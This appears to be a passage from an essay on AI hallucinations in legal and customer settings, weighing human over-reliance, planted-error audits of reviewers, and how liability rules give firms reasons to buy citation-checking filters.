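A more accurate model can lead to more errors in court filings if lawyers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose 5% of a model's drafts contain a fabrication and the lawyer catches 90% of these, so 0.5% of filings contain one. If a better model fabricates something in only 1% of drafts but the lawyer catches only 40% of these, the share of bad filings rises to 0.6%. In this example, the improvement does harm only if the share she misses rises more than fivefold, from 10% to over 50%. If she still caught 70%, only 0.3% of filings would contain a fabrication.

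Experiments show that people over-rely on AI, but they don't establish how fast attention falls. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applications using AI predictions of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse one. This is direct evidence for the objection, although the AI was not a language model.

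In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan used advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a course on using AI. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others. They evidently caught or ignored some of the bad advice, since following all of it would have lowered their scores further. The trial was small, and because the planted errors affected half the cases, it can't show how the doctors would have behaved if errors had been rare.

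The economist Joshua Gans, who helped build an AI teaching assistant called All Day TA, accepts that users become less attentive as a system becomes more reliable. Some professors told him that, for this reason, they didn't want a perfect assistant. He asked them why they didn't also choose a textbook known to contain errors. Gans thinks the best hallucination rate is above zero, but only because an assistant that never risked a false answer would refuse too many questions to be useful.

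His textbook reply is convincing for students, because nobody removes the textbook's errors afterwards. An employer can plant errors without harming anyone by removing them later. Airport security systems add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans and tell the screener afterwards, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many weapons they miss. A law firm could similarly add a few false citations to drafts and remove any that its lawyers overlook before filing. If the lawyers missed 12 of 20, the firm would know that its review was catching only about 40% of such errors, which is the kind of evidence Williams says is missing.

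*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because failing to check costs more than checking. New cases of invented citations show that some lawyers still don't check, and fines alone may be too small to deter them. If 2% of unchecked filings contain an invented case and courts notice half of them, a $5,000 fine is an expected cost of $50 per filing, which is less than the value of the time a proper check takes. Losing a client or a career is a much bigger deterrent, but it doesn't apply to people who represent themselves.

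### Why liability can pay for safeguards

Liability can still reduce errors when human attention fails, because a firm that must pay for mistakes can adopt safeguards that don't depend on people staying attentive. It can buy software that looks up every citation, limit what its chatbot may promise, or pay for tests of its reviewers.

Suppose a company's chatbot answers 100,000 customers a month and misleads 1% of them. Each wrong answer costs the customer $80 and the company $20. A filter that halves the error rate prevents 500 wrong answers a month, which saves the company $10,000 if customers bear their own losses and $50,000 if the company has to compensate them. If the filter costs $30,000 a month, the company will buy it only if it has to compensate customers. Liability creates this incentive without requiring a court or legislature to know the chatbot's error rate or decide how low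 it should be.

Liability can limit use only if victims notice the error, connect it to the company and find it worth complaining about. A publisher falsely accused of fraud has a strong reason to sue, but a customer who loses $80 rarely does, so small, scattered harms need a regulator or a group claim.

A firm may also respond by simply adding a disclaimer if courts accept one, as the Georgia court partly did. The Munich ruling removes that option, at least until the appeal. It also places the duty on the company that can add a filter for everyone. This matters most for users who can't check the answers themselves. Someone who represents himself at an employment tribunal may have no way to tell whether a case exists, but the company that supplies his chatbot can make the chatbot look up every citation before showing it.
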